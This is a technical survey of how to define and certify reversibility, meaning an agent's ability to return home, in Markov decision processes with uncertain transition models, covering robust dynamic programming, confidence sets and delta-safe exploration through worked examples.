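# Reversibility When the Transition Model Is Uncertain

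## Being able to return, in one model and in a set of models

An action is reversible if the agent, which may be a robot, a program or a person, can afterwards get back to where it was, or to some other place it must not lose access to. A skier who drops into a valley can come back up only if the valley has a lift. Often the skier does not know whether it has one. The definition of "can get back" must then account for several possible valleys, and there is more than one reasonable way to make it precise.

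This question belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, and to formal verification, in which researchers prove that a system behaves as it should. Most earlier work on exploration in reinforcement learning assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other state. The efficiency guarantees of the usual algorithms hold only under this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot recover on its own.

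### Return when the agent knows the model

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a rover's base camp stands at the top of a sandy slope, and the rover can be in three states: Camp, Slope and Pit. At Camp it can stay or drive down to Slope. On Slope it can climb straight up or take a shortcut along the edge. Climbing straight up brings it to Camp with probability 0.9 and leaves it on Slope with probability 0.1. The shortcut brings it to Camp with probability 0.8 and drops it into Pit with probability 0.2. Once in Pit, it stays there whatever it does. The transition model is the table of these probabilities, one for each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened before.

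A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the most general kind, which may use the whole history of states and actions and may also randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. Stationary policies are enough for the rover, but memory will matter once the model is uncertain.

Let Camp be home. Under the policy "always climb", the probability that the rover is still on Slope after n attempts is 0.1 to the power n. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the rover gets home with probability one, and return is called almost sure. With the shortcut, the rover gets home with probability 0.8. If the shortcut were the only way up, return from Slope would meet a safety level (a required probability of return) of at most 0.8. The probability of getting home from Pit is zero, so Pit is a trap.

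Almost-sure return depends on the support of each transition, meaning the set of next states that have non-zero probability, and not on the exact probabilities. If the success rate of a climb drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the rover still gets home with probability one, though it needs 100 attempts on average instead of about 1.1. But if a climb ends in Pit once in a thousand times, no policy returns with certainty. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that the states with almost-sure return depend only on the graph of possible transitions, and fast graph algorithms find them. A simple version removes every state from which no path leads home, then every action that might lead to a removed state, and repeats until nothing changes. For the rover, this removes Pit and then the shortcut, but keeps Slope because climbing is still available.

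The conditions above allow return to take any number of steps. A rover with a limited battery would need to be able to return within a fixed number of steps, a stricter condition that Moldovan and Abbeel list as a variant.

### Chance inside a model, ignorance about the model

The 0.1 chance of a failed climb is part of how the slope works, and the rover cannot remove it by studying the slope. Not knowing whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.6 is a different kind of uncertainty. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a car in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. If the same force is applied twice, the car reaches slightly different speeds, for reasons too complex to track. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their ignorance of its exact weight is epistemic uncertainty, which a better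 scale reduces. A set of transition models combines the two, because each model contains chance and the agent does not know which model is true.

The probability of return can depend on whether the sand's condition is fixed or changes between attempts. Suppose the sand is either firm, so every climb succeeds, or loose, so every climb fails, each with probability one half. If its condition is fixed, the rover gets home with probability one half, however many times it tries. If the sand instead becomes firm or loose independently before each attempt, with equal probability, the rover gets home within n attempts with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to one as n grows.

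Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call these cases static and resampled transition models. In their example, the system stays in its start state at each step with probability X, where X is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that it has not left after ten steps is 1 in 11 if X is drawn once, and 1 in 1,024 if X is redrawn at each step. Planning with the average of the plausible models treats uncertainty about a fixed model as if the model were resampled at every step. On the sandy slope, this mistake makes an outcome with a 50% chance look certain.

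### Three ways to describe the ignorance

The simplest description is the set of all models that fit the data. The agent starts with a list of candidates and removes those its observations contradict. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) do this for a finite list. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it keeps the models that give s′ a non-zero probability and permanently removes the rest. The set can also be infinite. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers systems in which each action has a single outcome, and assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes. One observed transition then confines the outcome of a nearby one to a circle, which is wider the further away the observation was.

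Under this description, if the true model is among the candidates at the start, it is certain to remain among them. But the description leaves most of the information in the data unused. For example, if a climb succeeds with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.2 in another, no record of successes and failures, however long or lopsided, rules out either model.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a common way to build a confidence set from data. The method estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, puts an interval around the estimate, and divides the permitted failure probability α equally among the intervals. The rover has three states, two actions and three possible next states, so there are 18 intervals, each of which may fail with probability α/18. With probability at least 1 − α, the true model lies inside all of them. When it does, a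 policy's lowest return probability over the set is a lower bound on its true return probability. The 1 − α guarantee applies to the procedure before the data are collected. Afterwards, the true model is either inside the set or outside it, and the agent cannot tell which.

How wide are such intervals? *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses the radius

r = 2√(p̂ι/(N − 1)) + 14ι/(3(N − 1)), with ι = log(TSA/α),

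where p̂ is the observed frequency, N (at least 2) the number of tries, T the number of episodes, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Say the rover has climbed 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes without once ending in Pit, and take α = 0.05. The interval for falling into Pit then runs from 0 to about 0.055. So the set still contains models in which a climb sometimes ends in the trap, and no policy that uses the climb returns with probability one in all of them. Counting can push the upper end down but never to zero. To certify almost-sure return from random transitions, the agent needs some further assumption, for example a known smallest non-zero probability.

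The remaining description is a belief, a probability distribution over models that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. After each transition, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability of that transition under the model, then rescales the weights to sum to one. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) works through a card game in which the deck holds two copies of either card 1 or card 2 and one copy of the other. A player who initially gives probability 3/4 to card 2 being the doubled one raises it to 6/7 after drawing card 2, or lowers it to 3/5 after drawing card 1.

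The probability of returning under a belief is an average over models. If the agent gives weight 0.99 to a model in which its policy always returns and 0.01 to one in which it never does, the policy returns with probability 0.99 under the belief but with probability zero in the worst case. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by such an average, which must reach a chosen safety level. The gap between the average and the worst case closes only at probability one. No model's probability can exceed one, so the average can equal one only if the policy returns with certainty in every model that has non-zero weight. Bordais and Raskin prove that this agreement extends to probabilities arbitrarily close to one.

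### One return policy for all models, or one for each

For a fixed home H and model set M, let R(m, π, s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s and following policy π ever reaches H when m is the true model. Almost-sure return can be extended from one model to the set in two natural ways.

Uniform return from s: there is a policy π such that R(m, π, s) = 1 for every m in M.

Per-model return from s: for every m in M there is a policy π_m such that R(m, π_m, s) = 1.

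Replacing "= 1" with "≥ δ" gives the versions at safety level δ. Uniform return implies per-model return, because the one policy π can serve as π_m for every m. The converse fails in general, because per-model return allows the policy to depend on m, which the agent does not know.

Per-model return describes whether an agent that had the true map could return, while uniform return describes whether an agent without the map can. Uniform return is much harder to check. Per-model return takes one graph search for each model, but van der Vegt and colleagues proved that deciding uniform return for a finite list of models is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

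### The fork

Moldovan and Abbeel give the smallest example in which the definitions differ. From its home state S, the agent can step to state B. Two roads leave B, the left one through state L and the right one through state U. In model m_L only the left road leads home, and in model m_R only the right road does. The agent gives each model probability one half and cannot tell them apart from anything it sees at S or on the way to B.

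Per-model return holds at B because the agent can return by going left in m_L and right in m_R. Moldovan and Abbeel considered a definition of safety requiring only that, with probability at least δ, the true model has some return policy. They rejected it because of the fork. A return policy is certain to exist there, so the step to B passes the test at every safety level, yet they judged it plainly unsafe. Whether they were right depends on where the wrong road leads.

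Suppose the wrong road ends in a trap. Let q be the probability that the agent's return policy goes left at B. The agent then gets home with probability q if m_L is true and 1 − q if m_R is true. Uniform return is impossible because it requires both probabilities to be one, and they sum to one. The agent maximizes its worst-case probability of getting home by tossing a fair coin, which gives one half in each model. Under the belief, the average probability is one half whatever q is. The earlier conclusion stands, and the agent's chance of getting home falls as roads are added. With ten roads, only one of which leads home, per-model return still holds with certainty, but the agent gets home one time in ten.

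If the wrong road instead loops back to B, the agent can go left first, then go right if it finds itself at B again. This single policy succeeds in both models, so uniform return holds and the step to B is reversible. The policy requires the agent to remember that it has tried the left road. An agent without memory that always goes left would circle forever in m_R, but one that tosses a coin at each visit would get home with probability one, after two tries on average. Badings and colleagues make the same point with a similar pair of models, in which the agent needs either memory or randomisation to reach its target.

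Uniform return also holds if the trap stays but a sign at B points to the road home. The agent reads the sign, rules out the model it contradicts, and follows the right policy for the remaining one. Van der Vegt and colleagues give a slightly more complex example with three models and two questions that the agent may ask. One question separates the first model from the other two, and the other separates those two from each other. A guess leads to the target only if it names the true model, so guessing straight away may fail, but the agent always succeeds if it asks first.

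Signs can also be noisy. In the card game of Bordais and Raskin, the player may draw cards (with replacement, in effect) as often as it likes before guessing which card is doubled. No finite number of draws identifies the doubled card with certainty, so no policy wins with probability one. But by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a misleading majority after 100 draws is below 0.4 percent, and the player can make it as low as it wants by drawing more. If the signs at the fork were noisy in the same way, return would be limit-sure, meaning achievable with any probability below one.

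All these versions have the same two roads and the same two models, but they differ in what the agent must risk to find out which model is true. In the version with the trap and no sign, the agent learns which model is true by entering the left road, but if the answer is "right", it is already in the trap and can no longer use the answer. Per-model return fails to become uniform return because finding out is irreversible.

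This gives a general sufficient condition for uniform return. Suppose the agent can run a test from s that, whichever model m is true, ends with probability one, identifies m, and leaves the agent in a state from which almost-sure return is possible in m. Then uniform return holds at s, because the agent can run the test and then follow π_m. The condition is not necessary. If a third road led home from B in both models, the agent could take it without ever learning which model it was in.

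### What happens when the model set shrinks

As the agent learns, it rules models out. This can only help.

Claim: if M′ is a subset of M, every state with uniform return over M has uniform return over M′.

To prove this, let π be a policy with R(m, π, s) = 1 for every m in M. Every m in M′ also belongs to M, so R(m, π, s) = 1 for every m in M′.

Van der Vegt and colleagues use this fact to save computation, since a winning policy for a large set of models also wins for all its subsets. The same proof holds for any fixed safety level and for per-model return. During exploration, a step the agent rightly refuses may therefore become available later, while a state with a certified way to return will still have one.

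Moldovan and Abbeel show this happening in a small grid world. Each square has a height between 1 and 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one run, a move to the south-east at first counts as unsafe because the known part of the map contains no path back. After the agent has seen more of the map from elsewhere, the same move counts as safe. An earlier workshop version of Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* requires actions to be eventually reversible, though not necessarily at once, so the way back may be a long detour.

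The claim guarantees that the returnable region never shrinks, but not that it grows. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a related problem in which the agent must satisfy safety constraints forever rather than get home. They prove that the feasible zone likewise never shrinks, and that it can keep growing only if data from inside it rule out some possible outcome of an action outside it. Exploration stalls without an assumption that relates distant places to familiar ones, such as a limit on how fast outcomes can change from one state to the next. Even with such an assumption, the final zone may be smaller than full knowledge would allow. At the fork with the trap, the two models differ only beyond B, so driving around near S cannot distinguish them unless the agent has reason to think the ground near S resembles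 the ground beyond B. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which the dynamics of different places are correlated, and regard such correlations as usually necessary for safe exploration.

The premise that the set only shrinks holds automatically when the agent strikes out contradicted models. It can fail when the agent recomputes confidence sets from fresh frequencies, because a model excluded from an earlier set can reappear in a later one. The usual remedy is to intersect each new set with the previous ones, as *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* does. With a belief, the set of models with non-zero weight never grows, so the claim applies at probability one, but not at lower safety levels. Suppose that the agent at the trap fork gives m_L probability 0.9, so that going left from B meets a safety level of 0.8. A misleading observation that lowers this probability to 0.7 takes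 B out of the returnable region, even if m_L is true.

### When the set misses the true model

Everything so far relies on the true model being in M. If it is, taking the true model as the only member of M′ in the claim above shows that every state with uniform return over M allows return in the true model. Yang and colleagues call a model set that contains the true model well-calibrated, and they assume such a set in their guarantees.

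If the true model is outside the set, the agent has no guarantee of return at all. Suppose the agent at the trap fork has wrongly discarded m_R. Over the one remaining model, B has uniform return with probability one. The agent steps to B and goes left, but because m_R is true, its chance of getting home is zero. The proof that the certified region grows as the set shrinks also holds when the discarded model is the true one, so an agent that discards models too readily will see its certified region expand. An empty set would certify every state, since a condition on "every m in M" is trivially met when M has no members. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* avoids an empty set by keeping the old confidence set when its intersection with the new one is empty. An empty intersection shows that at least one of the two sets excludes the true model, but not which one.

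A return guarantee based on a confidence set must therefore account for α, the probability that the set misses the true model. If a policy returns with probability one in every model of the set, the agent returns with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in both the data and the trajectory. At safety level δ, this probability is at least (1 − α)δ. An agent that rebuilds its set a hundred times, with a one percent chance of missing the true model each time, may have no guarantee left. It needs a sequence of sets that, with high probability, all contain the true model. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) uses such a sequence, in which all the sets over T episodes contain the true model with probability at least 1 − 4α, where α = 1/T².

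In episodic learning, the agent starts afresh in each episode, so a miss can spoil at most T episodes. With that choice of α, a miss has probability 4/T², so the expected damage is at most 4/T episodes, which vanishes as T grows. If a miss leads an agent with no reset into a trap, the agent loses everything that would have come afterward, and there may be no limit to how much that is. It makes sense for such an agent to choose a much smaller α, even though this widens the intervals and shrinks the certified region.

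The choice of α guards only against unlucky samples, and it assumes that the system is fixed and that the agent has described its states correctly. If rain softens the slope between climbs, or if the rover treats two kinds of sand as a single state, the true model may never have been among the candidates, whatever the value of α. More data of the same kind will then make the agent more confident but no safer.

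## 2003 to 2010: planning against the worst model in a set

Even when the true model is in the set, the agent must still find a return policy that works in every model of the set, and a set built from intervals contains infinitely many. In the early 2000s two groups found a way to do this one step at a time. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, look for the policy with the best expected result in the worst model of the set. Both papers appeared in journals in 2005. Grand-Clément traces the problem to Satia and Lave in 1973, but according to Iyengar the earlier methods took at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning.

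Both works describe the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imagined opponent, called nature, then picks the model in which that policy does worst. Nature stands for taking a minimum over the models, so the real environment need not be hostile.

### The recursion

Suppose that each state s and action a has its own set P(s, a) of plausible next-state distributions, and that nature may combine any choice at one pair with any choice at another. Such a model set is called (s, a)-rectangular. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of getting home within k steps that the agent can guarantee from s. At home, Vₖ is 1 for every k. Everywhere else V₀ is 0, and

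Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) Vₖ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The agent picks the action and nature picks the distribution. As k grows, Vₖ rises towards V, the return probability that the agent can guarantee with no limit on time. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* gives the same equation for V itself. It matters that the computation starts from zero. In a trap the equation for V reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies, and only the start from zero gives the right answer.

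Suppose the rover is on its sandy slope again, with Camp as home, but its engineers know the probabilities only roughly. A climb from Slope ends in Pit with probability between 0 and 0.05, leaves the rover on Slope with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise reaches Camp. The shortcut ends in Pit with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise reaches Camp. The worst model puts as much probability as these ranges allow on the next states with the lowest values. For the climb, that means 0.05 on Pit, 0.4 on Slope and 0.55 on Camp. For the shortcut, it means 0.3 on Pit and 0.7 on Camp.

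| Steps allowed | Climb | Shortcut | Guaranteed return from Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.882 | 0.70 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.882 = 0.903 | 0.70 | 0.903 |
| No limit | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.917 = 0.917 | 0.70 | 0.917 |

The rover should climb if it has two or more steps left. With only one left, it should take the shortcut, because a failed climb would leave no time to try again. As the number of steps grows, the probability of return approaches the solution of V = 0.55 + 0.4V, which is 11/12. In the original model, where a climb never ended in Pit, eventual return was certain.

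The extra computation comes from finding the minimum over P(s, a). In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that a simple bisection search finds this minimum for several statistically sensible sets. Planning over N steps to accuracy ε then takes only about log(N/ε) times as much computation as ordinary planning.

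### What rectangularity buys and what it gives up

The recursion works because a worst case for the whole journey splits into a worst case for the next move and a worst case for the rest, as Iyengar's proof makes explicit. This split requires that nature's choice at one state and action not restrict its later choices, which rectangularity guarantees. Iyengar criticised Nilim and El Ghaoui for writing down the recursion without stating this condition. When the condition holds, the agent needs to know only its current state and the number of steps left, and gains nothing from remembering earlier steps or randomising its actions.

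Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove, for expected costs, that it does not matter whether the agent or nature chooses first. The same argument applies to the probability of getting home, so the best return probability that one policy can guarantee in all models equals the best return probability in the worst single model. At any safety level below that value, uniform return and per-model return therefore agree, although they differed at the fork.

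They agree because the fork is not an (s, a)-rectangular set. In one of its two models only the left road from B leads home, and in the other only the right road does, so the two destinations are linked. The set becomes rectangular only if each road's destination can vary independently. Grand-Clément calls the result the rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. The fork's extension has four models, including one in which neither road leads home. No return policy exists in that model, so both kinds of return fail at B.

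The loss is serious when the wrong road loops back, because the agent could then get home with certainty by trying left and then right, yet its guaranteed return over the rectangular extension is zero. A sign at B would not help either, because the extension removes the link between what the sign says and which road is open. The recursion therefore assigns no value to what the agent learns. Its answer is safe, since enlarging the set cannot raise the guaranteed value, but it may rule out steps that are reversible.

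Iyengar warned that rectangularity is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets transition probabilities vary independently across states but keeps the links between actions in the same state. The fork satisfies this condition because all the uncertainty is at B.

### A fixed nature and a changing one

Cutting the links in effect lets nature change the model during the journey. Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish stationary uncertainty, in which nature picks one model and keeps it, from time-varying uncertainty, in which it may pick a new model from the set at every step. Grand-Clément divides the time-varying cases by what nature knows when it picks. For the fork, the guaranteed probabilities of getting home from B are as follows.

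| What nature may do | Wrong road loops back to B | Wrong road ends in a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one of the two models for good | 1 | 1/2 |
| Switch at each visit, before the agent picks a road | 1 | 1/2 |
| Switch at each visit, after the agent has picked a road | 0 | 0 |

When nature fixes the model and the wrong road loops back, the agent needs at most two tries. If nature may switch the model before each try, alternating between left and right can fail forever, because nature can close each road just before the agent tries it. The agent must instead toss a coin at every visit, which gets it home with probability one half each time and eventually with probability one. If nature may switch after seeing the agent's choice, it can always close the road the agent picks. This last case gives the same answer as the rectangular extension.

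Learning helps only if what the agent learns stays true. Grand-Clément gives an example where an agent chooses between two actions at every second step, and one of them earns a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses 10 percent of its value for each step of delay. An agent that tosses a coin every time earns 2.37 in total. If one of two models holds throughout, an agent that remembers the outcome of its first try earns 4.29. If the model can switch between the two, remembering does not help, and 2.37 is the most the agent can guarantee.

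Most systems in which return matters are closer to the fixed case. A slope, for example, does not change in response to a rover's choices. Confidence sets also assume a fixed model, because pooling samples taken at different times makes sense only if the model stays the same. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the fixed problem hard to solve, so they built their sets on the assumption that the model is fixed and then planned as though it could change, which errs on the side of caution.

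Over an (s, a)-rectangular set with no time limit, the worst-case value is the same whether nature can change the transition distributions at each step or must fix them at the start. Once V has converged, the same distribution attains the minimum every time a given state and action recur, so changing it would not lower the value further. With a limited number of steps, the two values can differ because the worst distribution may depend on the time left. For discounted costs, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that this gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

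### Why links between states make planning hard

Keeping the links makes the problem harder to solve. Grand-Clément, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, shows that for general sets, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through n towns can visit each town exactly once.

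The original proof uses the count of discounted visits to a starting state, but it can be restated directly in terms of return. A truck leaves its depot in one town and drives from town to town at random, with no decisions to make. On each leg, it breaks down permanently with probability 0.1. The model set contains every table of next-town probabilities that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities leaving each town sum to one and the probabilities entering each town also sum to one.

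If the trip back to the depot takes τ legs, the truck survives it with probability 0.9 to the power τ. The condition on entering probabilities keeps the average of τ at n or below. Because 0.9 to the power τ is convex in τ, the average survival probability is at least 0.9ⁿ, with equality only if every trip takes exactly n legs. Nature can arrange that only if the road network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Deciding whether the worst-case return probability is as low as 0.9ⁿ therefore also decides whether such a cycle exists.

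The recursion would apply if nature could choose each town's outgoing probabilities separately, but the condition on entering probabilities makes the choice for one town depend on the choices for the others.

Researchers have only recently worked out much of the exact complexity, even for rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) considers sets described by linear inequalities, including intervals and the L1 sets below. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, a computer can find the worst case of a given policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For s-rectangular sets, the known upper bound is PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for the decision problem would settle a long-standing open question about parity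 games, a family of two-player games on graphs.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove a stronger result for a narrower case, sets in which each probability differs from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations their algorithm needs depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. A fast algorithm for discounted rewards does not guarantee a fast one for the probability of ever getting home, which involves no discounting. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for discounted problems slow down as the discount factor approaches one.

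### Building the set from counts

To run the recursion, the agent needs a set P(s, a) for every state and action. A common choice is the set of all distributions within some L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common.

In 2003 Weissman and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories published a bound on how far observed frequencies stray from the truth. As *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates it, if p̂ holds the frequencies of n independent samples from a distribution p over S outcomes, then

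Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The L1 distance is twice the largest error in p̂'s estimate of the probability of any group of outcomes. There are 2^S − 2 such groups, excluding the empty group and the full one, whose probabilities are always 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of overestimating a given group's probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2), and adding up these chances gives the bound. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proves a slightly coarser version using Hoeffding's inequality and a similar sum.

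Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives the radius

r = √(2 ln((2^S − 2)/α) / n).

The agent needs four times as many samples to halve the radius. The radius depends on the failure probability α only through a logarithm, so making α much smaller widens the set only a little.

UCRL2, a learning algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, made such L1 sets standard in work on exploration. It plans for the best model in the set rather than the worst, so that little-tried actions look attractive. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) still uses a version of the Weissman bound that holds at all times simultaneously, which an agent needs if it keeps rebuilding its sets.

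*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gets the same protection by dividing the failure probability among all possible numbers of visits. For an action the agent has never tried, the method sets the radius to 2, so the set contains every distribution. If there is a trap, one of these distributions leads straight into it, and the guaranteed return through the untried action is zero.

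### A ten-step corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, ten moves from home. A move is known to have only five possible endpoints: the next cell, the same cell, the cell behind, a side niche, or a stairwell the robot cannot climb out of. The robot has 1,000 samples of the forward move from each of the ten cells, all of which ended in the next cell. Let α be 0.01 for each cell.

With S = 5, the radius is √(2 ln(3,000)/1,000), or about 0.127. Moving probability from the next cell to the stairwell changes two entries by the same amount, so nature can move half the radius, about 0.063. The recursion then multiplies the guaranteed return by 0.937 for each cell, which gives 0.937¹⁰, or about 0.52, over ten cells. With probability at least 0.9, all ten sets contain the true distributions.

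| Samples per cell | L1 radius | Probability nature can move to the stairwell | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

To certify return at a safety level of 0.99, the robot would need about four million samples in each cell, all of them successful. A corridor ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as many samples per cell for the same guarantee. In a corridor of 100 cells, 100,000 samples per cell give a worst-case probability of return of only 0.53.

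If the robot also divided α to allow for up to 100,000 rebuilt sets per cell, its guarantee would fall from 0.52 to 0.35 at 1,000 samples, but only from 0.94 to 0.91 at 100,000 samples.

The worst-case probability of return never reaches one, because the radius stays above zero no matter how many samples the robot collects. As with the intervals for the rover's climb, certifying almost-sure return requires a further assumption, such as a known lower bound on the non-zero probabilities or a set that excludes outcomes the robot has never observed.

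### Are worst-case sets too cautious?

A worst-case return of 0.52 looks much too low after 10,000 successes and no failures, and most of the shortfall comes from the L1 set. If the true chance of ending in the stairwell were 0.063, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row in a single cell would be below 10⁻²⁸, so the data all but rule out this model. The L1 set still includes it because the Weissman bound has to hold for every possible true distribution, including ones whose samples vary far more than the robot's do.

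A tighter set fixes much of this problem. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) points out that an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval bounds any single probability at least as tightly as an L1 set does. If the robot divides α = 0.01 among five such intervals, one for each outcome, its guarantee at 1,000 samples rises from 0.52 to 0.93. When no failures occur, the possible loss per cell also shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

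Nilim and El Ghaoui had already objected that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They preferred likelihood regions, which contain only the models that make the observed data reasonably probable. *Beyond Confidence Regions* instead builds tighter sets from a belief about the model.

Even with a tighter set for each cell, the worst model in the set can make every cell as bad as its own data allow. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object to assuming such an adversarial model, using the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

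Known structure can link some of the transition probabilities that rectangularity lets vary independently. If the floor is known to be the same throughout the corridor, the robot can pool its 10,000 samples into one estimate. With binomial intervals and the same overall failure probability of 0.1, its guaranteed return rises from 0.93 to above 0.99.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* extends this idea to places that are related but not identical. In its main example, a Mars rover collects samples and returns home while receiving commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives depends on the rover's position in a known way and on the channels' unknown reliability. Each interval learned for this probability at one position therefore narrows the range of possible reliabilities, which narrows the probability ranges at all other positions.

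Schnitzer, Abate and Parker tested this on 100,000 simulated journeys. In one version of the rover task, the lower bound on the policy's probability of success was 0 with separate intervals and 0.488 with the links. In an aircraft task, the links raised the lower bound only from 0.67 to about 0.72.

Planning with all the links intact would face the NP-hardness described above. The method therefore uses the links to shrink the set of models, then replaces the reduced set with a slightly larger rectangular one, over which the recursion works. The guarantee also depends on the assumed structure being correct. The data can sometimes show that it is wrong, because a wrong structure may leave no model that fits all the intervals. If the structure is correct, the probability that no model fits is at most the total failure probability of the intervals.

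Abate and colleagues keep the same set of models but change how the agent chooses among policies with the same worst case. In one of their examples, an action reaches a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and another action reaches it with probability 2ξ. In the worst case, ξ is zero and neither action can reach the state, so worst-case planning ranks them equally. They call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in some. They look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, which in this example takes the action with probability 2ξ. An agent looking for a way home can use the same rule when every route has the same worst-case chance of return. The rule may improve its actual chance of getting home without improving the worst-case chance.

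## 2012: returning with a chosen probability under a belief about the dynamics

Worst-case planning finds an agent the best way home, but an exploring agent also has to learn something while it is out. Moldovan and Abbeel saw no way to use Nilim and El Ghaoui's method to keep safety at a required level while optimising a separate exploration objective. They also considered guaranteed return too strict a requirement for most physical systems, because there is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine. Their 2012 proposal lets the agent explore as much as it can, provided that its probability of getting home, averaged over a belief about the transition model, stays at or above a chosen level.

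### Delta-safe policies

An agent sets out from home under an outbound policy π_o. At some time T its operators recall it, perhaps because it is low on fuel, and it switches to a return policy π_r. Let S_T be its state at that moment. As before, R(m, π, s) is the probability of ever reaching home from s under policy π when m is the true model. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

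E[ R(P, π_r, S_T) ] ≥ δ.

Here P is a transition model drawn from the belief. The expectation averages over P, the recall time, and the states the agent may have reached by then if P is the true model. The agent must use the same return policy for every P, so the step to B at the fork with the trap fails at any level well above one half.

The average combines randomness within a model with the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct, and δ does not distinguish between them. A policy can be 0.8-safe because one return in five fails by chance under dynamics the agent knows perfectly, or because the agent gives weight 0.2 to a model in which return is impossible.

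In Moldovan and Abbeel's main version, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at every step. They set γ to 0.99 in small test worlds and 0.999 in a larger one, so the agent waits about 100 or 1,000 steps on average. The choice of γ affects which plans count as safe. With γ = 0.999, the recall comes within the first 3,911 steps with probability 0.98, so a plan to wander on firm ground for that long and then drop into a pit for good is 0.98-safe. Because the definition protects the agent at the moment of recall, it gives little protection to a mission that goes on much longer than expected. The method also works with a recall at a fixed time.

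### Two simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel use a small example to argue against the simpler approach, taken in some earlier work in control theory, of marking some states and actions as safe and forbidding the rest. From the start S, action a leads to state B with probability 0.8 and to a sink E, which has no exit, with probability 0.2. At B the agent can go back to S, visit a further state F, or take action c. Action c leaves it at B with probability 0.9 and sends it to E with probability 0.1.

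An agent that goes to B and then moves back and forth between B and F is safe at level 0.8. An agent that goes to B and repeats c forever ends in E with probability one. Both take action a at S and visit B, so no label on that action or state can distinguish the safe policy from the unsafe one.

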